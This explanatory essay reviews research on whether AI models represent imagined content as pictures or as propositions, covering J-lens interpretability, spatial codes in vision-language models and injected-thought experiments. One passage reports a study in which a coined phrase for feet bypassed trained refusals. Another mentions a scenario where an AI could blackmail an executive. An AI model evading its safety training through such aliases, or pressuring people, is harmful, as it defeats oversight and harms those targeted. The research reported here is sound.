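A simple explanation would be that ChatGPT uses a separate image model, which has memorized the posters while the language model has not. Aerni and colleagues think the two kinds of output probably share a representation, but they don't know how the system works. They also chose posters that ChatGPT could reproduce well, and excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two Grok models because they could not. The experiment therefore shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

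### Names for faces, colours and corners

To rule out a separate memory for images, Aerni and colleagues trained two smaller models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, in which one language model helps produce both text and images. They changed only the language model, not the components that encode and decode images, so anything the models learned had to be in the language model.

They first taught the models to draw 600 invented people from their names, covering every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. The models drew these attributes accurately, but were only about a third as accurate when choosing them from a list of words, barely better than the score of about 20 per cent expected from guessing.

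In the other experiment, each colour, pattern, shape and position in a set of 840 simple images had its own made-up word. Each prompt consisted of four of these words, such as those for red, striped, triangle and top left. The researchers trained the models on 672 of the combinations and tested them on the other 168. The models also drew the new combinations accurately, so they had not just memorised whole pictures.

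Their answers in words were again poor. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97 per cent of its images, but when asked which corner a made-up word meant, it did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It named shapes correctly about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

The training had linked the made-up words only to pictures, not descriptions. Aerni and colleagues compare the result to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot reliably infer that B is A. Harmon is also weak at text in general, though it answered simple control questions about faces better than questions about the people it had learned to draw.

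### Separate formats or separate routes

One explanation is that the models store this knowledge in a depictive format that they cannot use to write sentences. Another is that drawing and describing could use the same representation, but training has taught the models to retrieve it only when drawing. Similarly, people can sometimes type a password that they cannot recite.

Aerni and colleagues also report a safety experiment that fits the second explanation. They taught Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with the phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it on text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 per cent of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24 per cent of those that used the new phrase. Two of the three trained models never refused requests that used the phrase.

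If the difficulty lies in the route, practice with some facts might make others available. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested this with invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. The training captions named the player, but only the picture showed the number. After this training, three models were much better at drawing the facts than at stating them:

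| | Correct in pictures (%) | Correct in words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1 | 61 | 20 |
| GLM-Omni | 54 | 15 |
| BAGEL | 31 | 9 |
| Guessing in words | – | 16 |

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in training more generally, in which language helps models generate images but learning to generate images does little for their other abilities.

Li and colleagues then gave the models practice questions about half the people and objects. Average accuracy on questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in pictures, rose for SenseNova-U1 and BAGEL but fell for GLM-Omni. Practice that combined drawing an image, observing it and answering in words helped more than practice questions alone.

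These gains are evidence for separate routes, because the models had never seen the facts stated in words. But practice could also have taught them to translate from a depictive format. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to give a valid answer, since before the practice BAGEL got only 24 per cent on questions about relative size, where guessing would give 50.

The jersey numbers are harder to explain by separate routes. SenseNova-U1 drew 88 per cent of them correctly but stated none. After text-only practice, the models answered 72 per cent of the number questions they had practised, but still none about the other players. The models might store a jersey number as the appearance of its digits, which would favour separate formats. A question about a jersey number also has far more possible answers than a choice between larger and smaller, so a weak link between drawing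 and describing would be harder to detect.

Knowledge can transfer more easily when a drawing consists of ordinary text. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to turn descriptions of layouts into grids of characters. Its accuracy on questions about layouts described in text rose from 75.0 to 82.2 per cent, without drawing a grid first. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report that learning to produce ASCII art improves a model's ability to interpret it. But these models learned a general skill, which may transfer more easily than facts about a particular poster or player.

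Copying activations would be a more direct test of the two explanations. Suppose a model has learned to use red when drawing from a made-up word but can't define the word. Researchers could record its activations as it starts to draw, then insert them while it answers a question about the word's meaning. If it now answers "red", the two tasks share a usable code and the model had failed to retrieve it. If the inserted activations don't affect the answer but still control the colour of a drawing, the codes probably differ. Before concluding this, the researchers should try several layers and check whether a simple translation, learned from other words, makes the code usable for answering in words.

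Different codes could still share a format, since both could be propositional. The images with made-up words give some reason to expect this. Janus-Pro and Harmon could combine a known colour, pattern, shape and position in ways they had never seen, as a system with separate, reusable symbols could. The models might therefore store what they could draw but not describe as a list, such as COLOUR(red) and POSITION(top left), which becomes a picture only as they generate the image.

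## What a model holds in mind when told to imagine something

Researchers can compare a model's drawing of a face with its activations, but when a model only imagines something, its output may contain no trace of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to look for such unspoken content. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Claude wrote only that sentence, but partway through "crookedly", the researchers could read "orange" from its activations, and at some layers also "imagine" and "imagery".

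The paper's method, the J-lens, converts every activation into a ranked list of words, whatever the activation's format. The citrus result could easily look like a glimpse of a mental image, but what we can infer from it about format depends on where those words come from.

### From an activation to a list of words

The J-lens estimates what an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ for token t alters the final-layer activations at t and, through attention, at later tokens. This effect is close to linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian records it. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer changes with one number in layer ℓ.

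The Jacobian is different for every text. In a recipe, a representation of oranges may lead to "peel", while in a story about a greengrocer it may lead to "crate". The researchers wanted the general tendency to mention oranges, so they averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts and over pairs of tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply the model's own unembedding, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

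lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

Imagine a tiny model whose activations have two entries and whose vocabulary has two words:

```
h = (3, 1)       J =  0  1       W_U:  wall    (1, 0)
                      2  0             orange  (0, 1)
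```

Multiplying h by J gives (0×3 + 1×1, 2×3 + 0×1) = (1, 6). Without the rescaling, "wall" scores 1 and "orange" scores 6. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W_U to h, which gives 3 for "wall" and 1 for "orange". The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same content, and the J-lens corrects for layers that don't.

Each word also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. In the tiny model, the vector for "orange" is (2, 0), which is the word's row in W_U multiplied by J. Its dot product with h is 2×3 + 0×1 = 6, the same score as before.

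A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce, usually no more than 25, each added in a positive amount. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such mixture, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance. The readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the next word of the output instead.

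### "Orange" and "imagery"

In the citrus experiment, the researchers read Claude's activations at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first at a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. At intermediate layers, the top words were "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

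When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the J-lens readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the prompt, so the J-lens can detect results that Claude has computed without writing them down.

The citrus readout requires much less of the model, and the appearance of "orange" after a prompt about citrus fruits may owe more to association than to imagining. In further tests of the copying task, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it to the top of the readout on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it had only a modest additional effect. Instructions still mattered, since describing the concept as irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level for a bare mention.

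Another experiment supports this suspicion. When Claude read a list of animals, the readout after the word "shark" already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few items, it included nearly all 80 animals on the list, even those Claude hadn't read yet. The researchers conclude that the model represents a category by activating many of its members together. "Orange" and "lemon" could similarly stand for citrus fruit in general. A depictive image would have to show some number of fruits, each with a size and a position, and the readout gives none of these. It also doesn't distinguish the fruit from the colour, since both are called "orange".

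The word "imagery" in the readout is no better as evidence of an image. It shows that the activation made Claude more likely to say the word, which would also be true if Claude had only understood the instruction. A person with aphantasia given the same instruction would also be ready to say "imagery".

### A small part of the activation with a large effect

The researchers used a different task to test how much J-space matters. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the readout. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

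For each concept, they then recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

They repeated the split for questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal appears in the question. For these intermediate steps, the J-space part carried about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table shows how often each swap had the intended effect:

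| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five answers | Two-step question: target answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that when the remainder had an effect, it was mostly because later layers used it to write the concept into J-space. Blocking that route removed nearly all of the effect.

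In the naming task, the researchers rescaled every swap to the same size, although a part with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance is naturally almost four times shorter than the remainder. These figures therefore compare the parts' effects at equal size, not their usual contributions. The tests also score words, and the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so some link with naming is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The two-step questions are less open to this objection because "spider" is never the answer, but their answers are still words, and neither task requires the model to use a layout.

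Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda's group had moderate success reproducing the effect of telling a model what to think about in Qwen 3.6 27B, but could not reproduce the results on arithmetic and rhyme. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests these questions were too easy, and accepts the main claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory.

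### Do the words behave like symbols?

J-space has several properties that a defender of propositional images would expect, including interchangeable contents. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", that single edit changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 48 swaps between countries, 42 produced the intended answer. Claude seems to use the same part to answer different questions, as different sentences can use the same word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the contents of J-space to the way some people "think in words".

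The contents of J-space also tend to be all or nothing. The researchers fed Claude an artificial blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, where J-space begins to carry meaningful content, the activation stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other.

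The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see a parallel with human thought. They note that J-space activity is "spiky", meaning a few words score far above the rest. They argue that humans evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought", which runs on continuous neural activity but behaves as if it used discrete symbols. They would expect such a system to be spiky. They present the parallel as an idea to explore further and don't claim to have demonstrated it.

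A depictive image of an orange could also make a model much more likely to say "orange" than anything else, so a spiky readout doesn't rule out a depictive image. The jump between countries is suggestive, but a blend of France and China has no sensible meaning, so we would expect a system to settle on one. Blending two positions, such as column 2 and column 6, would be more revealing because the midpoint, column 4, is also a meaningful position.

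A propositional format also needs a way to relate its symbols. LEFT-OF(cup, book) specifies which object is on the left, but a readout with "cup", "left" and "book" doesn't. The researchers point out that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" likewise doesn't show how the concepts are bound together, and they think the model may impose a richer structure that their method can't detect. So far, J-space seems to contain concepts that propositional thought could use, but not the structure needed to combine them into propositions.

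### What a vocabulary leaves out

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token, so it misses anything that has no single token. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing for Eleos AI Research in the same collection as Dehaene and colleagues, distinguish J-space from a hypothetical "W-space" that contains whatever the model really uses as its workspace. On their view, J-space only approximates part of W-space. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which mean the same thing, and none for "sheepdog". W-space might have one representation for dogs, another for sheepdogs, and others for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted upon.

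Nanda's replication illustrates how the vocabulary shapes the result. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or poetry, the readout often contained tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Weakening the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, which the J-lens can't find because no single English token expresses them. If so, the J-lens would miss an internal state in one model that it finds in another because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

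Spatial layouts are even harder to name than questions about meaning. One test case is Claude's count of the characters in a line of text, which an earlier study found on a curve in a smaller Claude model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width and broke the lines at about the right place, but the readout contained almost no number words. When it was asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect the line breaks.

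The model therefore used a spatial quantity that the J-lens could not detect, and converted it into a word when a question required one. An imagined layout could work the same way. Someone who looked only at the J-lens readout would conclude that the model thinks in words, because they would see the layout only after the model had put it into words.

But one experiment gives some reason to doubt that the unread part of the activation contains an imagined layout. The researchers showed Claude a JavaScript function after the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python". In other trials, they asked it to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. They measured how strongly the readout featured the name of the imagined property. They also used a probe for the property itself, with the probe's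 J-space part removed, and compared the results with those for text that really had the property.

The instruction to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, while real examples moved the probe by three to six. Asking Claude to imagine a word in capitals made it more ready to say "caps" but did not produce the state that real capitals produce. Both sides of the imagery debate expect imagining to reuse some of the states that seeing produces, so this result counts against a mind's eye of any format, at least for these properties.

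The result has limits. The original text was still in the model's context, and a person looking at a lowercase word still sees it in lowercase while imagining it in capitals. The probe tested only one direction for each property, and only at the text's own tokens, so it could have missed an imagined version encoded in another direction or at other tokens. Also, none of the four properties involves the layout of a scene.

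The paper offers little direct evidence about pictures. Its introduction mentions the J-lens showing Claude recognising an image of a face, but the appendices refer to an ASCII face, which is text. The researchers suggest that J-space may seem so verbal because their account is incomplete, or because words really are privileged, since a language model can act only by producing tokens. If the second explanation is right, they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual component to their workspace.

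Models that draw posters they can't describe would be good test cases for this prediction. If a model produces pictures as a sequence of image tokens, researchers could calculate the average Jacobian for those tokens as well as for words, which would give them a lens that returns pieces of pictures. But its output would look pictorial for the same reason that the J-lens output looks verbal, so they would still need interventions to establish the format of the model's representations.

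### Tools that return phrases, prose or pictures

How language-like an activation appears depends on the tool used to read it. On a text in which an AI system could blackmail an executive, the J-lens returned the fragment "black". The "template lens", which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, returned "blackmail". The "oracle lens" uses a trained network to propose phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. On the same text, but in a smaller model, it returned "blackmail him by revealing".

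That phrase has a verb and an object, which the J-lens readout lacks, but its grammar comes from the network that wrote it. The researchers had set the tool to produce four-token phrases, and when they set it to sixteen tokens, it produced something close to full sentences. The activations may well contain the relation between the parties, but the phrase doesn't show that they contain it as a verb and an object.

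Natural-language autoencoders go further and describe activations in prose. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Xeno-Interpretability* that reconstruction quality measures how much information survives the translation into language. This is a sensible check on an activation's content, but it can't establish the activation's format. For example, a program can rebuild a photograph exactly from a written description of every pixel's colour, even though the photograph isn't prose.

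Training the two networks together also adds the risk that the first will write something untrue that the second learns to treat as a useful signal, as two people might agree that "the weather is fine" means "sell the shares". The Anthropic researchers expect their oracle lens to make fewer things up because they train its reconstructing network beforehand and then keep it fixed, but it recovers considerably less of the activation.

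An activation can also be converted into a picture. In *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, Furuichi and Tan (2026) inserted two small networks into the middle of LFM3-1.7B, a 24-layer text model. The first turns each activation into a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in 32 colours, and the second turns the picture back into an activation, from which the model continues.

At first, Furuichi and Tan trained the networks only to reconstruct the activations, and the pictures looked like noise. They then chose 1,613 ready-made symbols, such as a drawing of a ram, and rewarded the first network for producing the symbol whose concept best matched the activation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity between the pictures and their assigned symbols was 0.224 with this training and −0.001 without it. The training also roughly doubled the reconstruction error, from 0.144 to 0.303, so the pictures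 preserved the activations more accurately when they looked like noise.

Even the recognisable pictures carried much of their information in details that a viewer would overlook. Furuichi and Tan took the positions where the pictures most resembled their symbols and changed 1 per cent of the pixels, about ten per picture, to random colours. The pictures' similarity to their symbols fell only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.880, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled from 41 to 84.

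The pictures influence the model's predictions. After "My favorite animal is the", its top prediction was "elephant". When Furuichi and Tan replaced the picture at "the" with a symbol for milk, the top prediction became "milk". In 72 such trials, the word for the new symbol was among the top ten predictions 37 times and ranked first 14 times. This shows that the second network had learned to convert a symbol into an activation for its concept, which it could also have learned to do if each concept had been assigned a number instead of a picture.

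The method doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Both networks treat a picture as a list of 1,024 numbers and have no information about which pixels are neighbours. If Furuichi and Tan had scrambled the pixels of all 1,613 symbols in the same way before training, the networks should have learned equally well, though every picture would have been unrecognisable. Pylyshyn's objection to grids in computers applies here, since the pixels are neighbours only because someone displays them side by side.

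Prose and pictures therefore both reflect choices researchers made when building the tool. Pierucci and colleagues suggest a way around this by separating two tasks that researchers often combine. The first is to locate a representation, change it and measure the effects. The second is to express its content in human terms. They argue that the first can succeed when the second fails, because a model might use distinctions for which people have no concept. They also argue mathematically that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than finite descriptions can pick out. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that any model uses the extra properties, but their distinction between the two tasks is useful for studying mental images whether or not any model does.

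Researchers could tell a model to imagine an orange to the left of a lemon while it copies a sentence, then reverse the two fruits in a second run. After each run, they would ask it to draw the scene in SVG while blocking its attention to the original instruction, so that it had to use what it represented while copying. The J-lens might return the same words in both runs. If it does, and J-space is only a collection of words, swapping the J-space parts of the activations between runs should leave the drawings unchanged. If swapping the rest of the activations reverses the fruits' positions, the layout depends on information that the J-lens can't translate into words. Researchers could then remove parts of the activations outside J-space to see whether the errors affect a particular fruit wherever it appears or whichever fruit is in a particular position.

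## Pictures as input, and whether imagined content is mistaken for seen content

Both the depictive and propositional views of imagery imply that a vision-language model told to imagine an orange on the left should enter some of the states that a picture of one would cause. Only the depictive view implies that these states should include the picture's layout. Comparing imagined and seen oranges in this way makes sense only if the picture's layout reaches the language model, but the image encoder might pass on little more than a summary.

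### What reaches the language model

McCarty and Morales, whose letter puzzles led them towards a propositional explanation, write that pictorial information is "lost very early" in the language model, even when the input is a picture. They cite *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025), but its results are more mixed.

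Tartaglini and colleagues showed three models scatter plots of coloured shapes and trained probes to predict each shape's coordinates. In all three image encoders, the probes were always right, even for combinations of coordinates missing from their training data. In LLaVA-OneVision's language model, accuracy fell sharply and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2's language model, which receives the picture at several layers instead of as image tokens in the sequence, accuracy rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3's language model, it stayed fairly high. Only the LLaVA-OneVision result fits the claim that the information is lost early, and a linear probe can fail there even if the information is still present in another form.

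*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) suggests that spatial layout does survive. It examined what attention passes on from the image tokens in three models, including LLaVA-OneVision, and found enough information to separate objects from their background and to match points between pictures. Separating an object from its background requires information about which patches it covers. This finding is compatible with the previous one because much of a picture's layout lies in the order of its tokens. A model can keep that order without any activation explicitly encoding that the red square is at (3, 5).

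*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in late layers, the activation at an image token tends to match words for the object in that patch of the image. The image tokens are then rather like a labeled map, though of something seen rather than imagined.

Tartaglini and colleagues also gave the models the correct coordinates of the points in a picture as text. This made LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision much better at tasks such as finding the distance between two points, but it made all three models worse at questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as whether the points were strongly correlated. The list contained everything needed for an answer, so the models must get something from the picture that they can't easily recover from coordinates. Kosslyn claimed this kind of advantage for depictive representations, but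 the result may also just mean that these models handle long lists of numbers badly.

### Places attached to objects, and places of their own

To find out how a model connects an object with its place, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, pasted objects into each cell of a four-by-four grid and asked questions such as "Is there a cup?" They recorded the activation at the object's name and calculated a "spatial ID" for each cell:

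Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(object at i, j) − φ̄(object)]

Here φ is the activation when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄ is its average over all 16 cells. Subtracting φ̄ removes information about cups in general, and averaging over many objects leaves the part that depends on location. The spatial IDs form a rough grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction.

Kang and colleagues then changed the spatial IDs while 11 models answered questions about photographs. The edits reversed the model's preference between two opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", in a median of 64.6 per cent of cases. Noise of the same size reversed it in 29.5 per cent, so disturbing the activations has some effect by itself, but the difference is large. Moving an object's ID to a place between two other objects also made a model more likely to say that the object was between them,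 so the edits did more than promote the word "left".

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, and swapped activations between the runs. Swapping activations at the image tokens changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping them at the object's name changed it only in a narrow band of middle layers. Position information therefore seems to pass from the image tokens to the name. There it works like AT(cup, 2, 2), a coordinate attached to an object, and an empty place has no name to which a coordinate could be attached.

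Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, attribute a larger role to the image tokens. They showed models three items in a row or column and trained a probe on the tokens covering the items to tell which was first, second or third. The probe also read these positions from background tokens, in strips lined up with the items. The language model builds its own position code on the objects' tokens, but this matters mainly when the vision encoder's signal is damaged or missing. Strengthening the encoder's signal across all image tokens corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' wrong answers about photographs.

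The strips may appear simply because every image token encodes its own row and column. A probe trained on objects in fixed positions would then output "first" anywhere in the first strip, whether or not the token there had any information about the nearby object. Even so, empty places would have codes, which they don't have in a coordinate list. The strengthening changed the whole picture at once, so it is unknown whether the model uses the code for any particular empty place.

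The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Kang and colleagues suggest that attention copies a position code from the image tokens to the object's name, so they may have found a later stage of the process that Cui and colleagues describe. The accounts still differ on where the signal comes from. In their mathematical sketch, Kang and colleagues assume that attention picks out the object's own patch, whereas Cui and colleagues found the signal well beyond it.

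Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for a map in three dimensions. They showed two models videos in which a camera moved among 6 to 12 coloured shapes. Probes on the image tokens recovered colour and shape almost perfectly, but position only in part. Wang and Gao then averaged each object's activations over many scenes to estimate what depended on its identity, and removed that component. In the middle layers, what remained was arranged much like the scene. They measured this with

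E = ½ Σ w_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is what remains of object i's activation, and the weight w_ij is large when objects i and j are close together in the scene. E is low if neighbours have similar activations, and in the middle layers it was well below its value for randomly shuffled objects.

These are distances within the representation of one scene, as the definition of "depictive" requires. But the parts being compared are objects, and a set of coordinates would produce the same low E. There is also little evidence that the models rely on the map. When Wang and Gao shuffled the colours, 41.0 per cent of answers about distance changed, nearly as many as when they scrambled the layout (48.6 per cent). (If the questions identified objects by colour, some of the changed answers may have been right.) In their intervention, moving an activation along the map's main axis also moved a probe's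 estimate of the position, but a linear probe reading that axis would almost certainly respond this way.

Their training results are more persuasive. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on a test of spatial questions about real videos was 29.3 per cent. Adding a penalty on E during fine-tuning raised it to 35.6 per cent. Training the model to write out the coordinates as text did not help.

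Wang and Gao's three-dimensional map conflicts with Kang and colleagues' finding that, in LLaVA-1.5, changing an object's height in the picture also changed the model's answers about whether it was in front or behind. LLaVA-1.5 seems to treat depth as position on a flat picture. However, the two studies used different models, and a moving camera gives information about depth that a single photograph doesn't.

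### Words that fit a patch

If image tokens and words share features, a model could imagine a cat by activating the same "cat" feature that a picture activates. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features learned from text alone also describe image tokens. With ordinary training, the features often did not. The match improved only in late layers in Gemma models and stayed poor throughout LLaMA-3.1-8B. Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter between the image encoder and the language model to produce activations that the text features could reconstruct. This roughly tripled how often the most active features matched something visible in the picture.

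Some encoders were much better than others at keeping features in the right place. With DINOv2, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within the object's bounding box 93 per cent of the time. With CLIP, which learns by matching whole pictures to captions, the figure was 20 per cent, so a patch of background could activate "cat". When the locations were reliable, Kravets and colleagues could add "dog" only to the patches showing a cat, and the model described a dog on the same couch. Here text features are arranged depictively, according to where each concept appears in the picture.

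Other studies disagree about when pictures and words begin to share features. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) found that directions derived from text were no better than random ones at changing what LLaVA-NeXT reported about a picture, while directions derived from pictures worked well. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that features combining visual and verbal content appear in Gemma-3-4B only from about layer 20 of 34. Yet *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) recovered recognisable images of animals and seasons from the same model's first-layer representations of words.

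The difference is probably one of degree. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, a study described below compared 150 directions derived from pictures with 150 derived from text. The text direction closest to a picture direction was for the same concept in 4 per cent of cases at layer 13, 33 per cent at layer 37 and 67 per cent at layer 53, against 0.7 per cent by chance. The two kinds of direction overlap somewhat in early layers, but too weakly for one to replace the other.

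The model may no longer need the image tokens by the time the overlap is strong. When Rajaram and colleagues erased them after layer 12 of LLaVA-NeXT, its descriptions remained coherent, though a coherent description can still be wrong. *What's in the Image?* reports that models can give surprisingly detailed descriptions from the question's tokens alone. Those tokens are not arranged like the picture, so any layout the model still uses must be encoded within their activations, as the spatial IDs are.

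### Thoughts that researchers inject

A model that reuses states from seeing when it imagines might confuse what it imagined with what it saw. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart reality monitoring, a term that dates to a 1981 paper by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models for this ability in November 2026 in *Did I See It or Think It?*

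They showed each model a plain grey image or a picture of an object, and explained that they might inject a "thought" into its activations. The model had to name what it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought. They obtained a direction for each concept from requests such as "Tell me about pizza", much as the J-lens researchers had, and added it at the tokens of the answer:

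h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. When α is 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original activation.

With the grey image and a strength of 0.2 at layer 37 of 62, Gemma-3-27B correctly named the injected thought, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7 per cent of 150 trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only three times. Random directions of the same size produced no reports. The injection did not simply make the model say the word. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the injected word in 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 31.3 per cent in which it gave the exact word when they asked about thoughts.

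None of the other models showed this ability. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61 per cent of the injections but named only 3.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than in the "first word" control. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow the instructions for that control, so its score of 5.3 per cent is hard to interpret.

Even Gemma did not reliably distinguish injected objects from seen ones. Its reports of seeing the injected object on the grey image rose from 0 per cent at a strength of 0.1 to 22.7 per cent at 0.2 and 51 per cent at 0.4. Showing it a picture of an unrelated object cut correct thought reports from 34.7 to 2.7 per cent. The model usually still named the visible object, but it detected the injection in only 15.3 per cent of trials, down from 44.7. Results were similar with photographs instead of generated pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate rose instead, from 6.7 to 16.0 per cent, so a visible object does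 not always interfere.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts where pictures enter. For this they used directions derived from pictures, because those derived from text had no specific effect there. The table gives results for Gemma with a grey image:

| Where the concept entered | Strength | Said it saw the concept | Noticed an injection | Correct thought report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
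| Answer tokens, layer 37 | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Inside the image encoder | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |

The rows differ in layer, strength and type of direction, so they don't isolate the effect of position. But the model could detect a disturbance in the image tokens. It reported an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials when random directions were injected there, whereas it treated a recognisable concept as something it had seen. Using the same method to inject an absent object into the image tokens of photographs put the object in 87 per cent of the captions. When asked directly about the object, however, the model answered "yes" in at most 19 per cent of cases, up from 7 per cent without an injection.

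To find out when a visible object interferes, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced its image tokens with those of the grey image from a given layer upwards. Replacement from layer 5 or 15 restored correct thought reports to about 33 per cent. Replacement from layer 25 did not restore them, and in 69 to 77 per cent of trials the output described the injected concept as something seen. By that layer, the text tokens apparently already encoded that something was visible, and the injection determined what it was. The researchers favour this explanation but did not measure such a signal directly.

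These results provide very little evidence about layout. The intervention added the same direction to all 256 image tokens, so it specified no shape, edges or position for the pizza. Gemma still reported seeing one, which means that a model's report that it sees something is no evidence of a picture-like state.

### When people confuse the two

People make similar mistakes. In *An Experimental Study of Imagination* (1910), the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to look at a screen and imagine objects such as a banana or a leaf. Without their knowledge, a faint coloured picture of the object then appeared on the screen. They took it for their own mental image, and some were surprised that their banana was upright when they had tried to imagine it lying flat.

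Perky's participants mistook something they saw for something they imagined. Gemma's usual error was the reverse, but it could also make the participants' mistake. With a differently worded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures although nothing had been injected. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the visible object, such as "temptation" for an apple.

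Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming proposed an explanation for the human errors in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). They asked people to imagine a striped pattern while looking at visual noise, in which a faint real pattern might appear. Each person made only one judgement about whether a pattern was real, so nobody could learn from earlier trials what to expect. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain mixes the imagined and the seen signal, and that people judge the result to be real if

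imagined signal + seen signal > threshold

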